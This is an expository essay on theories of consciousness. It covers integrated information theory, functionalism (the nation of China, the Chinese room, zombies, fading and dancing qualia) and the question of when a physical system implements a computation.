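In integrated information theory, system integrated information (φₛ) measures how much information a system's present state carries about its states one step earlier and one step later, beyond what its parts carry separately. The calculation considers cuts into two or more parts. *System Integrated Information* (2022) uses small networks to show how a "fault line", where connections are sparse, lowers φₛ. A system is conscious only if its φₛ is higher than that of every other system that overlaps with it. In the 2004 version of the theory, complexes could overlap, and a single neuron could belong to several.

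Φ now measures how much consciousness such a system has. It adds up contributions from every "distinction", a group of units whose causes and effects you can't fully explain from its parts, and from every "relation", a set of overlapping distinctions. Ten distinctions that all share a unit in the same state have 2^10 − 1 − 10 = 1,013 relations among them, and each extra distinction roughly doubles the number.

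Aaronson's calculation doesn't carry over to this version, and for some years nobody had proved that a growing family of systems could have ever higher Φ and still count as conscious under the new rules. Mayeux (2026) found such a family in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*. Mayeux presents it as mathematics and takes no position on whether IIT is true, but it works as a simpler version of Aaronson's counterexample.

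His system is a ring of gates. Each gate takes input from itself and the next two gates clockwise, and it comes on if an odd number of those three are on. Suppose the ring has N gates, where N is at least 8 and not a multiple of 3. Mayeux proved that the ring has a higher φₛ than any smaller group of gates within it, so IIT counts the whole ring as a single conscious system. When all the gates are on,

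Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where ⌊N²/8⌋ means N²/8 rounded down. With 20 gates Φ is over 26 million, and with 40 gates it is over 1.8 × 10^46. The reason is that every run of three or more neighbouring gates is a distinction, and a great many of these runs overlap. Mayeux checked the whole proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

The counterexample therefore still holds, and it is now much smaller. Alireza Zaeemzadeh and Tononi had suggested in *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) that the highest values of Φ would come from densely connected, grid-like systems. The ring has only three inputs per gate, and its shape is closer to Aaronson's line than to Tononi's grid. Mayeux proves nothing about lines, but it is no longer safe to assume that a long, thin network has a tiny Φ.

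### How much experience would a grid have?

Barrett and colleagues think that critics make too much of such examples, because a high Φ need not mean a lot of consciousness in any ordinary sense. According to IIT, a grid in which every gate is off and stays off would experience an empty space, with no objects, thoughts or sense of time. It would have this experience when someone first assembled it, and no further experiences while nothing changed. Barrett and colleagues suggest describing consciousness by several quantities, including how much its contents vary over time and how complex their structure is. By those standards, even a vast grid would have only a minimal kind of experience.

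Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* raises the related question of what it could mean for a grid to have a greater "amount" of consciousness than you. Presumably it doesn't mean that the grid has ten times as many experiences, or that its experiences are ten times as intense.

The same reply would cover Mayeux's ring when all its gates are on, since three is an odd number and every gate therefore stays on forever. But if only one gate starts on, the pattern changes at every step. Mayeux's proof that the ring is a single conscious system applies to every state, though his lower bound for Φ applies only when all the gates are on. A defender would then have to say that the ring's experiences change but remain very simple.

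This makes IIT easier to believe, but it doesn't settle whether a high Φ is sufficient for experience. If the grid has no experience at all, IIT is false, however little experience the theory attributes to it. Barrett and colleagues accept that some people will find even a minimally conscious grid hard to believe.

### IIT in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 more than 100 researchers, writing as "IIT-Concerned", called integrated information theory (IIT) unscientific and argued that nobody could test its core claims even in principle. The theory is difficult to test partly because it allows two systems to behave identically while only one of them has experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, accepted that a digital computer could simulate a human brain perfectly and experience almost nothing.

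The same year, the Cogitate Consortium published the results of a test in which 256 people looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brain activity. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this. The burst of activity that supporters of global workspace theory expected when a picture disappeared was also mostly absent. But the test concerned where and when activity occurs in human brains, so its results are not evidence about grids of gates.

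Barrett and colleagues raise the more basic problem that Φ has no definite value for a brain. To calculate it, you need to know how likely each future state is, given only the present state. In a brain, what happens next also depends on what happened earlier, at least at the levels of detail scientists normally use, and the theory has no settled way to deal with this. Even without that problem, the calculation would take far too long. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, there are about 10^467 ways to divide the 302 neurons of a nematode worm.

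A real ring of gates has a similar problem. Mayeux's gates are abstract units with nothing inside them, but a physical gate consists of transistors, which consist of atoms, and IIT requires us to consider every level of detail and find the one with the highest values. No one has done this for any physical object. A defender of IIT could therefore say that perhaps no real ring has the enormous Φ of the abstract one. But then nobody could say that a real brain has a high Φ either.

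Some researchers now distinguish strong IIT, the claim that experience is identical to the theory's quantities wherever they occur, from weak IIT, the search for measures that correlate with consciousness in particular settings, such as PCI in patients. Weak IIT doesn't imply that integration is sufficient for experience, so a ring of gates is not a counterexample to it.

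## Function: the nation of China, the Chinese room and gradual replacement

A ring of logic gates has no beliefs or aims, and no state that plays the role pain plays in us, so functionalists can agree that it feels nothing. To test functionalism, critics need a system whose states play all the causal roles that a person's mental states play. Nobody has built one, so philosophers imagine such systems and ask whether they would have experiences.

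### The nation of China

On a very crude functionalist theory, pain is a state that is caused by skin damage and that causes both a cry of "ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles the brow. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block points out that someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a tape recorder and two such states, and it would feel no pain. Functionalists reply that the real role of pain is much more complicated, so Block describes a system whose states have roles as complicated as those of a person's mental states.

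Suppose a table describes your whole mind. Each row lists what you do next, given your present state and sensory input. For example, if you are in state G and receive input 5, you might produce output 12 and go into state M. Block imagines an artificial body like yours with a crowd of tiny men in its head, each responsible for one row. A card on the wall shows the current state. When the card shows G and the light for input 5 comes on, the man with that row presses the button for output 12 and changes the card to M. He doesn't need to know what the body is doing.

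Block then replaces the tiny men with the people of China, because he thought the laws of nature were more likely to allow this version. *Introduction*, Pautz and Stoljar's opening chapter in a book about his work, quotes his description. Each of a billion people has a two-way radio connecting them to other people and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current letter where everyone can see it. The system could be functionally equivalent to you for an hour, but Block finds "prima facie doubt" about whether it has any qualitative states, such as the feel of a pain. Philosophers call these feels qualia, and a functional duplicate that lacks them has absent qualia.

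Block keeps the machine table the same but replaces the neurons with a nation of people. The functionalists he was criticising believed that pain simply is a state in such a table, which means nothing could be in that state without being in pain. They are wrong if a nation could, even in principle, be in that state without having any experience. The laws of nature might still ensure that anything in that state is in pain.

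A billion people may be far too few for the nation of China thought experiment. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland put the number of men needed at 10^30,000,000 or more. We get numbers like this by counting combinations. For example, a hundred million cells that are each either on or off have 2^100,000,000 possible combinations, or about 10^30,000,000, and a table needs a separate row for every combination that makes a difference. Our universe has no room for that many people, and nobody can picture them well enough to trust an intuition about them.

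We would need far fewer people if each did the job of one neuron instead of one row, though that would still take about 86 billion, roughly ten times the population of the world. This version would also copy a brain more closely, because huge numbers of people would be radioing one another at once. In Block's version, only one person acts at any moment and a single letter records the state of the whole mind, so the nation is rather like his lookup-table machine. The neuron version fits Chalmers's definition of functional organisation, which specifies a number of components, the states each can be in, and how each one's next state depends on the others and on the inputs.

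Chalmers grants that many people find it hard to believe that a crowd could have experiences. But he thinks it is just as hard to believe that 100 billion neurons could, and yet they do. Block's answer was that we know from our own case that brains have experiences, but we don't know this about nations. That is a good reason to be unsure whether the nation has experiences, but not a reason to think that it has none.

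### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room also replaces the machinery with a person, but it preserves a program rather than a whole causal organisation. As Schwitzgebel describes it, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with an enormous book of rules. When Chinese characters arrive through a slot, he follows the rules for arranging them alongside other characters and passes some characters back out. People outside take these as answers to their questions and might think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Yet Searle doesn't understand a word, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

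Searle considered brains to be machines, and he thought another machine could think if it had causal powers equivalent to a brain's. He objected to the idea that a program could be sufficient for thinking by itself, whatever runs it. So a functionalist who holds that thinking depends on the actual causes and effects inside a system, and not just on its program, could accept his conclusion.

The Chinese room supposedly lacks understanding, which is not the same as lacking experience. Schwitzgebel notes that Searle's 1980 paper doesn't address consciousness, although Searle later used the argument for that too. Doing so requires a further step from lack of understanding to lack of experience. If you overhear a conversation in a language you don't know, you don't understand it, but you still have experiences. So even if nothing in the room understands Chinese, there might be some experience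 in it besides Searle's own.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies, starting with the systems reply. On this view, Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

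But his head might then contain two minds. If you asked him in English where he grew up, he would say Denver, but if you asked in Chinese, the rules might lead him to write that he grew up in Shanghai, and he wouldn't know what he had written. When Searle says in English that he understands no Chinese, he speaks only for the mind that grew up in Denver. His own ignorance of Chinese can't show that there is no second mind, though he thought the idea absurd.

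Other critics propose adding something to the room, and lecture notes from MIT summarise two of these replies. The first adds a camera and robotic arms. Searle would answer that the camera's signals could reach him as more Chinese characters. The second has the rules copy the workings of a Chinese speaker's brain. He would answer that we could build the same organisation out of water pipes, and the pipes would understand nothing. In this second answer, Searle keeps the organisation of a brain the same and changes the material, much as Block did, and he relies on a similar intuition.

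Schwitzgebel considers this reliance on intuition the crucial weakness of the argument. People tend to picture a man with a thick book who produces an answer every few minutes. But the best language models, which can pass for human in short conversations, execute hundreds of trillions of instructions to deal with a complex input. At one instruction per second, without sleep, even a hundred trillion would take

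10^14 seconds ÷ (2.5 × 10^9 seconds in 80 years) = 40,000 lifetimes.

As with the lookup table, Schwitzgebel doubts that our intuitions are reliable at this scale. He thinks people who are sure the room wouldn't understand Chinese need an argument for that, but he does not conclude that it would.

### The luminous room

Searle later argued more generally that programs only manipulate symbols by their shapes, that minds have thoughts with meanings, and that manipulating symbols is not sufficient for meaning. In 1990 the Churchlands replied in *Could a Machine Think?*, an article for Scientific American, that one could have argued the same way against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In their example, a critic of Maxwell waves a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic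 waves, but the room stays pitch dark, so the critic concludes that electromagnetic waves are not sufficient for light.

The critic does make electromagnetic waves, but if he moves the magnet up and down once a second, they are about 300,000 kilometres long, while visible light oscillates some 500 trillion times a second. The Churchlands thought that Searle's room could be misleading in the same way, because it runs so slowly and on such a small scale. They argued that research, rather than common sense, should decide whether manipulating symbols can produce meaning, but they didn't claim that such a program would understand Chinese.

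Searle answered that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical powers that explain light, whereas a symbol has no powers beyond those of the ink or electric current that carries it. This is true of a program written in an unopened book, but the systems reply was always about a running program, which is a physical process with many effects.

### Zombies

In philosophy, a "zombie" is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Chalmers finds zombies conceivable, though not possible under our laws of nature. Your zombie would have the same neurons and functional organisation as you. It would do and say everything you do, including saying that it has a headache.

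One of Chalmers's arguments that zombies are conceivable starts with the nation of China. If we can coherently describe the nation without any experience, then experience doesn't follow by definition from having the right organisation. It doesn't follow from the definition of a neuron either, so we can replace the people with neurons and still have a coherent description of a system without experience. A zombie breathes and digests its food, so zombies don't support the view that living tissue provides something that function doesn't.

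Dennett denies that anyone can conceive of a zombie. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995), he argues that people who think they can have left out most of what the definition requires. A zombie would have to prefer one coffee to another, get used to a bad smell and lie awake wondering whether it was a zombie. Dennett compares removing consciousness while leaving these abilities intact to removing someone's health while leaving all their bodily functions and powers intact.

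Chalmers can answer that "health" and "gene" name things defined by what they do, and that "experience" does not. He and Dennett would then disagree about what "experience" means, and imagining the zombie in more detail is unlikely to settle that.

### Could you tell if your qualia were absent?

Sydney Shoemaker had already argued in *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975) that absent qualia are impossible. Pain makes you believe you are in pain, so a state that did everything pain does but felt like nothing would produce the same belief with the same confidence. You could never discover by introspection that the feeling was missing. But then, Shoemaker argued, you couldn't know that your own pains feel like anything. Since you do know this, he concluded, no state can do everything pain does without feeling like something.

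Block replied in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* that the feeling of pain might cause your belief that you are in pain, while something else caused the corresponding belief in the nation of China. Similarly, a wood fire may heat one house and a radiator another, and the fact that a radiator could heat the first house doesn't mean that the fire isn't heating it. Shoemaker answered Block in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, defending his original argument.

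Block's reply explains how qualia could affect what we believe even if absent qualia are possible. But Shoemaker can still ask how you know that your own pain has qualia. You would say that you can feel it, but someone in a state that functions like pain without feeling like anything would say the same. Perhaps this matters less than it seems to, since people who are awake can know that they are awake even though dreamers often believe that they are awake too.

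### Harry and Henrietta

The philosopher William Lycan thinks that people who deny experience to a functional duplicate have the harder case to make. In *Qualitative Experience in Machines*, he describes Harry, an android who looks human and behaves in any situation as a talented American adult might. The flow of information inside Harry is also much like ours. We attribute feelings to other people because of how they behave, and Harry gives us the same evidence. Lycan admits that something could outweigh this evidence, but the sceptic has to say what it is. Harry's origin in a workshop doesn't outweigh it, because we would expect a human being whom scientists had assembled cell by cell to have feelings.

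In a comment on Lycan's paper, Douglas Long objects that we can't assume Harry's behaviour is the same as ours. If a robot cries out when someone burns it, the cry might not express pain. Long thinks behaviour expresses feelings only in creatures with needs and interests of their own, and that Harry has only those of his makers. Lycan would ask why a need has to come from biology. An android that seeks power when its battery runs low has something like hunger, at least in its behaviour.

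Lycan's other character, Henrietta, begins as an ordinary woman. A virus is destroying her nervous system, so surgeons replace her neurons with electronic devices, a few at a time, until none are left. Her personality and poetry stay the same throughout. Anyone who thinks she ends up without experience must explain when she lost it, and would have to tell her so. Lycan adds that even if losing her last living cells counts as dying, we could still ask her about her funeral.

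### Fading qualia

Chalmers turned this kind of story into an argument that functional organisation is naturally sufficient for experience. He starts by supposing the opposite, that a system called Robot could have exactly your organisation but no experience, because it is made of silicon chips. Surgeons could then turn you into a copy of Robot step by step. They would replace one neuron with a chip that receives the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same ones. Then they would replace the neuron next to it and connect the two chips directly, and so on until you had no neurons left.

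Your organisation stays the same, but you start with rich experiences and end with none. So your experience either fades or disappears all at once. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, could end all your experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known basic law of nature contains a sudden jump of this kind.

If your experience fades, then halfway through you have become someone Chalmers calls Joe, who is at a basketball game. Joe sees pale pink and murky brown where you would see bright red and yellow uniforms, and he feels only a slight twinge where you would have a throbbing headache. But since his brain is organised exactly like yours, he raves about the colours and complains about his head. He is sincere and reasons as well as you do, but he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.

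Chalmers doesn't believe that a conscious, rational person could be so badly wrong. Your experience also fades when you fall asleep, but so does your ability to think and act, whereas Joe's abilities don't change at all. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience has not faded, and that Robot must have experiences too.

Searle had imagined that a person in Joe's position might notice himself going blind and want to shout this when the doctors hold up a red object, but hear his own voice say that he sees something red. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's head could produce this horrified thought. Joe's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if he were enjoying the game, and so is each chip in place of the neuron it replaced.

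The argument also applies if surgeons replace the neurons with tiny people instead of silicon chips. The result would closely resemble the nation of China. Fewer and fewer people could then do the work, using written records of each neuron's state, until one person did all of it. This would be a version of the Chinese room. Chalmers thinks that if each change preserves the causal organisation, the experience also survives, though it wouldn't belong to the person doing the work.

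### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experiences, they might differ from yours. For example, it might have the experience you would call blue whenever it looks at something red. If your experience changed gradually from red to blue, nobody along the way would need to be as badly mistaken as Joe, so Chalmers offers a second argument.

Suppose surgeons replace your brain with silicon, a tenth at a time. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to take you from one to the other, so at least one replacement must make a noticeable difference. For that replacement, the surgeons install the silicon circuit beside the neurons it would replace and add a switch that connects either the neurons or the silicon to the rest of your brain.

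Suppose you look at an apple while someone flips the switch back and forth. Your experience jumps between red and blue, but your brain's organisation is the same either way, so you don't flinch or say that anything is odd. You don't even think that the colour has changed, although you are paying full attention. Chalmers finds this extremely hard to believe. He adds that if it could happen, it might be happening to all of us now, because the molecules in our brains are constantly changing while their functions stay the same.

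The argument doesn't rule out small differences in experience, because you might not notice them. It also has trouble with slow systems. A person doing a neuron's job in the nation of China might take several seconds to do what the neuron does in a few thousandths of a second, so part of the nation couldn't keep up if we connected it to your brain. Chalmers suggests running the experiment on a faster version of the slow system. That leaves open whether changing the speed could change the experience, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed mattered and nothing else did.

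Neither argument shows that functional organisation is logically sufficient for experience. A person like Joe would be very strange, but the description of him contains no contradiction. Both arguments also start from the fact that we have experiences, which we know by having them, not by logic.

### Would Joe know?

Chalmers predicts that if somebody really installed the switch, the person would report no change. He is surely right, but the report would be the same even if the experience had changed. Zuboff, in *What Is a Mind?*, explains why with the example of a gadget that replaces a chunk of your brain. If the gadget affects the rest of your brain exactly as the chunk did, you will speak and behave exactly as you would have done. We therefore can't use the person's report, or Henrietta's poetry, to find out whether the experience is still there.

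Chalmers's case therefore depends on the principle that rational people aren't hugely mistaken about their own experience. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, reports that Block thinks such arguments assume what they are supposed to prove, because the dispute is about whether experience could change while behaviour stayed the same. According to Mogensen, Block also thinks that something is wrong with Joe. Joe's ability to tell what he is experiencing has failed completely, which could naturally be called a malfunction. Chalmers says that Joe's mind works as well as yours because it has the same organisation, but this assumes that organisation alone determines whether a mind is working properly.

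People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. But our evidence for the principle comes only from people whose brains consist of neurons. Anyone who supposes that Robot sincerely reports experiences it doesn't have will wonder why Joe, who has half as many chips, should be more trustworthy.

Mogensen tries to avoid both the sudden disappearance and the fading. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a brain, then as chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is activity in a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, bit by bit. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether it is a bronze statue, but it is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, there is no definite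 answer to whether Joe has your vivid experience of the game, but he definitely doesn't have a pale pink one. So he is never both definitely conscious and badly mistaken about what he experiences.

This reply works only if experience can have borderline cases, which Chalmers doubts. It also requires that no part of the brain can have an experience by itself. Otherwise, surgeons who replaced all the visual neurons first might leave Joe with sounds and smells but no sight, and he would be badly wrong about his own experience when he praised the uniforms. Mogensen acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial, but they are not eccentric. Someone who accepts them can accept Chalmers's principle about self-knowledge and still deny that Robot has any experience.

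Sudden disappearance also has defenders. Mogensen discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez (2024), who imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes at the rate

LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L depends on the number of active neurons. As L falls to −1/4, the highest steady level of vividness falls only to about 0.71. If L falls any further, zero is the only steady level left, so the loss of one more neuron can extinguish the experience. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think that vividness follows this equation. Vividness would also pass through every value between 0.71 and zero on the way down, so there would still be faded experience for a while.

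Mogensen prefers to compare the experience to a sentence about somebody's bright yellow socks, which a person writes over and over, pressing less hard on the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until no sentence is left on the page. An experience of a bright yellow uniform might also stay just as bright until the brain activity that carries it is gone.

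Chalmers once considered dancing qualia the stronger of his two arguments, but Mogensen reports that he now prefers fading qualia.

### Can anything else do a neuron's job?

One reader of Lycan's paper asked why Lycan was allowed to assume that someone could build Harry, when others weren't allowed to assume that experience requires living matter. The same question applies to the chips. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that perhaps only another neuron could do everything a neuron does.

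Besides firing, some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue and affects cells they have no direct connection to. The molecule ATP supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them, so a brain's metabolism and its signalling are hard to separate. Cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as startle responses. A neuron also changes as it works, so a chip that replaced it would have to change in the same way to keep matching its responses.

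Simulating all this chemistry on the chip might be too slow. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing power. A simulation that runs too slowly doesn't do the same job. If touching a hot pan caused a state that made you pull your hand away an hour later, that state would not have the role of pain.

Cao thinks that a brain's functions severely limit what it can be made of, but she doesn't say that experience depends on anything besides function. A brain's greyish-pink colour isn't one of its functions, for example, but probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green duplicate would be impossible under the laws of nature. The same may be true of a silicon duplicate.

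As Cao notes, this is compatible with Chalmers's principle that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. Chalmers says that if silicon couldn't do what neurons do, silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle. But then the principle might apply only to brains made of cells much like ours, and it would no longer give us a reason to think that Robot or Henrietta has experiences.

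Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao for many of his ideas on this subject, thinks it makes no sense to talk about a perfect functional duplicate in a different material. Functional similarity comes in degrees. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two processes might be slightly less synchronised. These differences add up as surgeons replace more neurons, so we have no reason to assume that the person's experience remains the same.

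Chalmers has replied that neurons are noisy and don't respond in exactly the same way every time, so a chip is as good as a neuron if its response falls within the range the neuron might have produced. Godfrey-Smith answers that this compares them on only one occasion. Neurons are always changing as a result of their own activity, and the effects build up over time.

This answer undermines the assumption that gradual replacement would leave a person's organisation unchanged, but it doesn't show that the differences would matter to experience. Your neurons also respond a little differently from one day to the next, and you don't lose your experiences as a result. Godfrey-Smith agrees that his objection leaves open whether a computer could reproduce everything important about a brain.

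### How fine does the description have to be?

A functionalist can describe what a system does in more or less detail. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends an undemanding view on which any system that connected inputs to outputs in the same way as your brain would have your experiences, whatever happened in between. Pelczar supports this with a version of the dancing qualia argument.

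If someone switched part of your brain for a circuit that sent the same signals to the rest of it, you wouldn't notice. This would be true even if the circuit had a completely different organisation inside, or looked up its signals in an enormous table. If switching to the table would change your experience, then people can fail to notice large changes in their own experience. Otherwise, much of the brain's inner organisation doesn't matter to experience.

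Chalmers could say that a person with the table in their head doesn't notice the change because they have a defect, since part of their brain now works differently. But Block can say the same about a person with chips in their head. Chalmers would have to explain why a change in organisation can stop someone from noticing but a change in material can't.

Functionalists who require more than the right inputs and outputs can easily reject the simplest counterexamples. The "ouch" machine matches only a few causes and effects of pain, and the Chinese room need only match a Chinese speaker's conversation. The nation of China in Block's version is in a single state at any time, whereas a brain has billions of separate parts. These systems count only against versions of functionalism on which matching a description that leaves out most of the brain's organisation is enough for experience.

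If functionalists also require a system to reproduce the timing of each neuron and the effects of nitric oxide, a nation of people with radios no longer qualifies. But a silicon brain may not qualify either, and functionalists usually want to allow for experience in creatures made of very different materials. They need a description that includes exactly the details that matter for experience, and nobody knows which those are.

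Of these systems, only the zombie has the same function as a person at every level of detail. For anyone who can conceive of it, the zombie counts against the logical sufficiency of function for experience, but not against its natural sufficiency. Evidence against natural sufficiency would require a real functional duplicate without experience, and the duplicate's reports would not help determine whether it had any.

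## What it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation

Even if functionalists knew which details of a brain's organisation matter for experience, they would still have to say when some other physical system has that organisation. This question is most pressing for computational functionalists, who hold that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for experience. If they are right, which computation a system carries out must be a fact about the system, not just a matter of how somebody describes it. Philosophers use the term "implementation" for the relation between a physical system and a computation it really carries out.

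### Putnam's rock

The philosopher Hilary Putnam helped develop functionalism and later rejected it. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that implementing a computation is far too easy. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* quotes his claim that "[e]very ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton." A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock.

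Take a machine with two states that always goes from A to B and from B to A. If it starts in A, it runs A, B, A, B. Now watch a rock for four minutes. It is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because light, gravity and heat from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. Call its states in the four successive minutes s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, and label them as follows:

| Time | State of the rock | Label for a two-state machine | Label for a three-state machine |
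|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | C |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | A |

For the two-state machine, "A" means "s₁ or s₃" and "B" means "s₂ or s₄". With these labels, the rock goes from A to B and back, as the machine's rule requires. The last column matches the same four minutes to a different machine, which goes from A to B to C and back to A. With enough moments and enough labels, you could match the rock to an automaton that describes a human mind.

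If implementing that automaton were sufficient for experience, the rock would have experiences like yours, far more than the faint experience Chalmers was prepared to grant a thermostat. *computation implementation cognition* adds that your brain would implement countless other automata too, so you ought to have all possible minds at once.

### What the rock would have done

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers sets aside the objection that "s₁ or s₃" is not a real state of the rock, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones. He objects instead that Putnam's labels cover only what happened, while a machine's rule also covers what would have happened. If the rule takes A to B, the system must be one that would go from A to B however it came to be in A. If a cloud had passed over at 12:01, the rock would have been a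 little cooler and might have entered a state that has no label. The rule may also include states that never come up in a particular run, and Putnam's labels don't cover those.

Chalmers then shows how to repair these faults. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that runs through a series of states whatever happens outside) and a dial (a part that stays in any position you put it in). The clock makes the sequence reliable. Each dial position starts a different sequence, which you can match to the automaton states that the first sequence didn't reach. Anything with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their states can lead to only one other.

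An automaton with inputs is harder to match, because our labels must also fit the runs that other inputs would have produced. Suppose the machine starts in A, switches between A and B when it receives a 1, and stays where it is when it receives a 0. If it receives three 1s, it runs A, B, A, B, and our labels still fit. But if the second input had been 0, the machine would have stayed in B, while a rock with a reliable clock would have gone on to s₃, which we labelled A.

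Chalmers found that even this requirement is too weak. Suppose one device prints 0 whatever number it is given, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first device also has a dial and a complete record of its past inputs, every possible history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. Each of those states can be labelled with the state the prime tester would have reached after the same inputs. Under this requirement, the first device then implements the prime tester without doing any arithmetic. By the same standard, two people who behaved alike would have the same mind, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

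His remedy is to describe a machine component by component, as he does a brain's functional organisation, and to require that each component have its own region of the physical system. For example, a prime tester might keep the number it is testing in one place and the divisor in another, and changing either would have to affect the rest in the right way. Very few physical systems have the structure that a complicated automaton of this kind requires.

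Others reach a similar result without matching states to labels. According to *Computational Implementation* (2016), a system implements a computational model when it reliably conforms to the model's instructions. The reliability requirement also rules out the rock, since a passing cloud would have been enough to stop it from conforming.

### Parts that never move

On either account, what a system computes depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. This is why the idle clamp on the replayed neurons was awkward for computational functionalists. Maudlin's 1989 machine raises the same problem.

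Suppose running a certain program on a certain input is sufficient for experience. Maudlin imagines a machine whose memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Somebody works out in advance every change the program would make on that one input, and arranges the troughs so that an arm travelling along the row makes those changes in order. The arm would do the same thing whatever the input, so the machine doesn't implement the program.

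Maudlin then attaches backup machinery that would take over and run the program properly if any trough were not as planned. The planned input never triggers this machinery. But the whole machine would now respond correctly to any input, so it implements the program. If you jam the backup machinery, the machine stops implementing the program, although the arm and the water move exactly as they did before. A computational functionalist seems to have to say that the experience depends on parts that never do anything. Maudlin concluded that the mind is not based on computation. Chalmers acknowledged the puzzle in a note and said it needed a thorough treatment of its own.

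In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) uses Chalmers's own method to argue against him. Bishop imagines a robot that looks steadily at a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Its program reproduces the organisation of a conscious system, so by Chalmers's principle it sees red. Bishop then deletes the program's unused paths one at a time, until only an unbranching list of steps remains. The robot's activity never changes. If the first robot sees red and the last sees nothing, deleting some piece of unused code must have dimmed the experience. Bishop finds this incredible and concludes that the unused paths can't matter, in which case the robot has no better claim to experience than Putnam's rock.

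Chalmers answered that the last robot is like a clockwork toy, because it has lost its sensitivity to input. Bishop replied that a fault could also leave the image of a red square stuck in the first robot's memory, and that the robot would surely go on seeing red. This comparison is weak because the faulty robot's program would still respond if the stored image changed, while no part of the last robot would respond to anything after Bishop's deletions. Chalmers had already made a similar point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brains would respond to a signal that reached the visual cortex, even if none ever does. But this difference doesn't explain why losing an unused ability should affect what the robot experiences now.

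One response is to count only the parts that are helping to produce the system's present state, which is the test that excluded the idle clamp. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* illustrates this with two memory cells, x and y. At each step, x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value, flipped if the input is 1. The system reads and rewrites both cells at every step, so the parts that would respond to a different input are the same parts that are working now. Maudlin's backup machinery fails the test, so jamming it does not affect whether the system carries out the computation. The test gives a sensible answer about the troughs but is harder to apply to brains, because many neurons are silent at any moment, and one that is silent now may have fired a second ago. The test therefore needs a rule for how long a part must be inactive to count as idle, and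 a reason for choosing that length of time.

Supporters of IIT accept that idle parts matter, as they do with the clamp. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inactive neurons, which could fire but don't, from inactivated ones, which can't. According to IIT, only the inactive ones contribute to experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) reports that researchers are now testing whether silent neurons contribute. A clear positive result would seriously undermine the intuition behind Maudlin's machine. Such a result may be hard to get, because if the neurons would have stayed silent anyway, inactivating them changes nothing else in the brain, including the activity that produces the person's report.

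### Which parts count?

In *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (2023), Shiller asks more generally what may count as a part. He treats a functional organisation as a long list of claims about unnamed parts. For example, one claim might be that if part A is in state X and part B is in state Y, A will change to state U. A system has the organisation if some way of dividing it into parts, which he calls a carving, makes all the claims true.

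Some carvings are very odd. Philosophers have invented the "incar", which is a car inside a garage. When you drive out, the incar ceases to exist and an "outcar" appears in its place. If any carving will do, functionalists have to accept some unlikely minds:

- Every year, a publisher brings out an atlas that shows the state of every neuron in one brain. The editors work out each new edition from a library copy of the last one. Over the decades, the editions go through the same changes as a living brain, in ink on paper.
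- A wall holds frozen human brains, one for every state a brain can be in. A computer moves an arrow from one to another, always choosing the brain whose state would come next. No frozen brain ever changes, but "the brain the arrow points to" behaves like a living one.
- A grid of numbered mirrors faces another mirror, so that each cell shows ever deeper reflections of the whole grid. No cell ever shows the same reflection twice, and each reflection contains the grid's entire history, much like the record of inputs in Chalmers's example.

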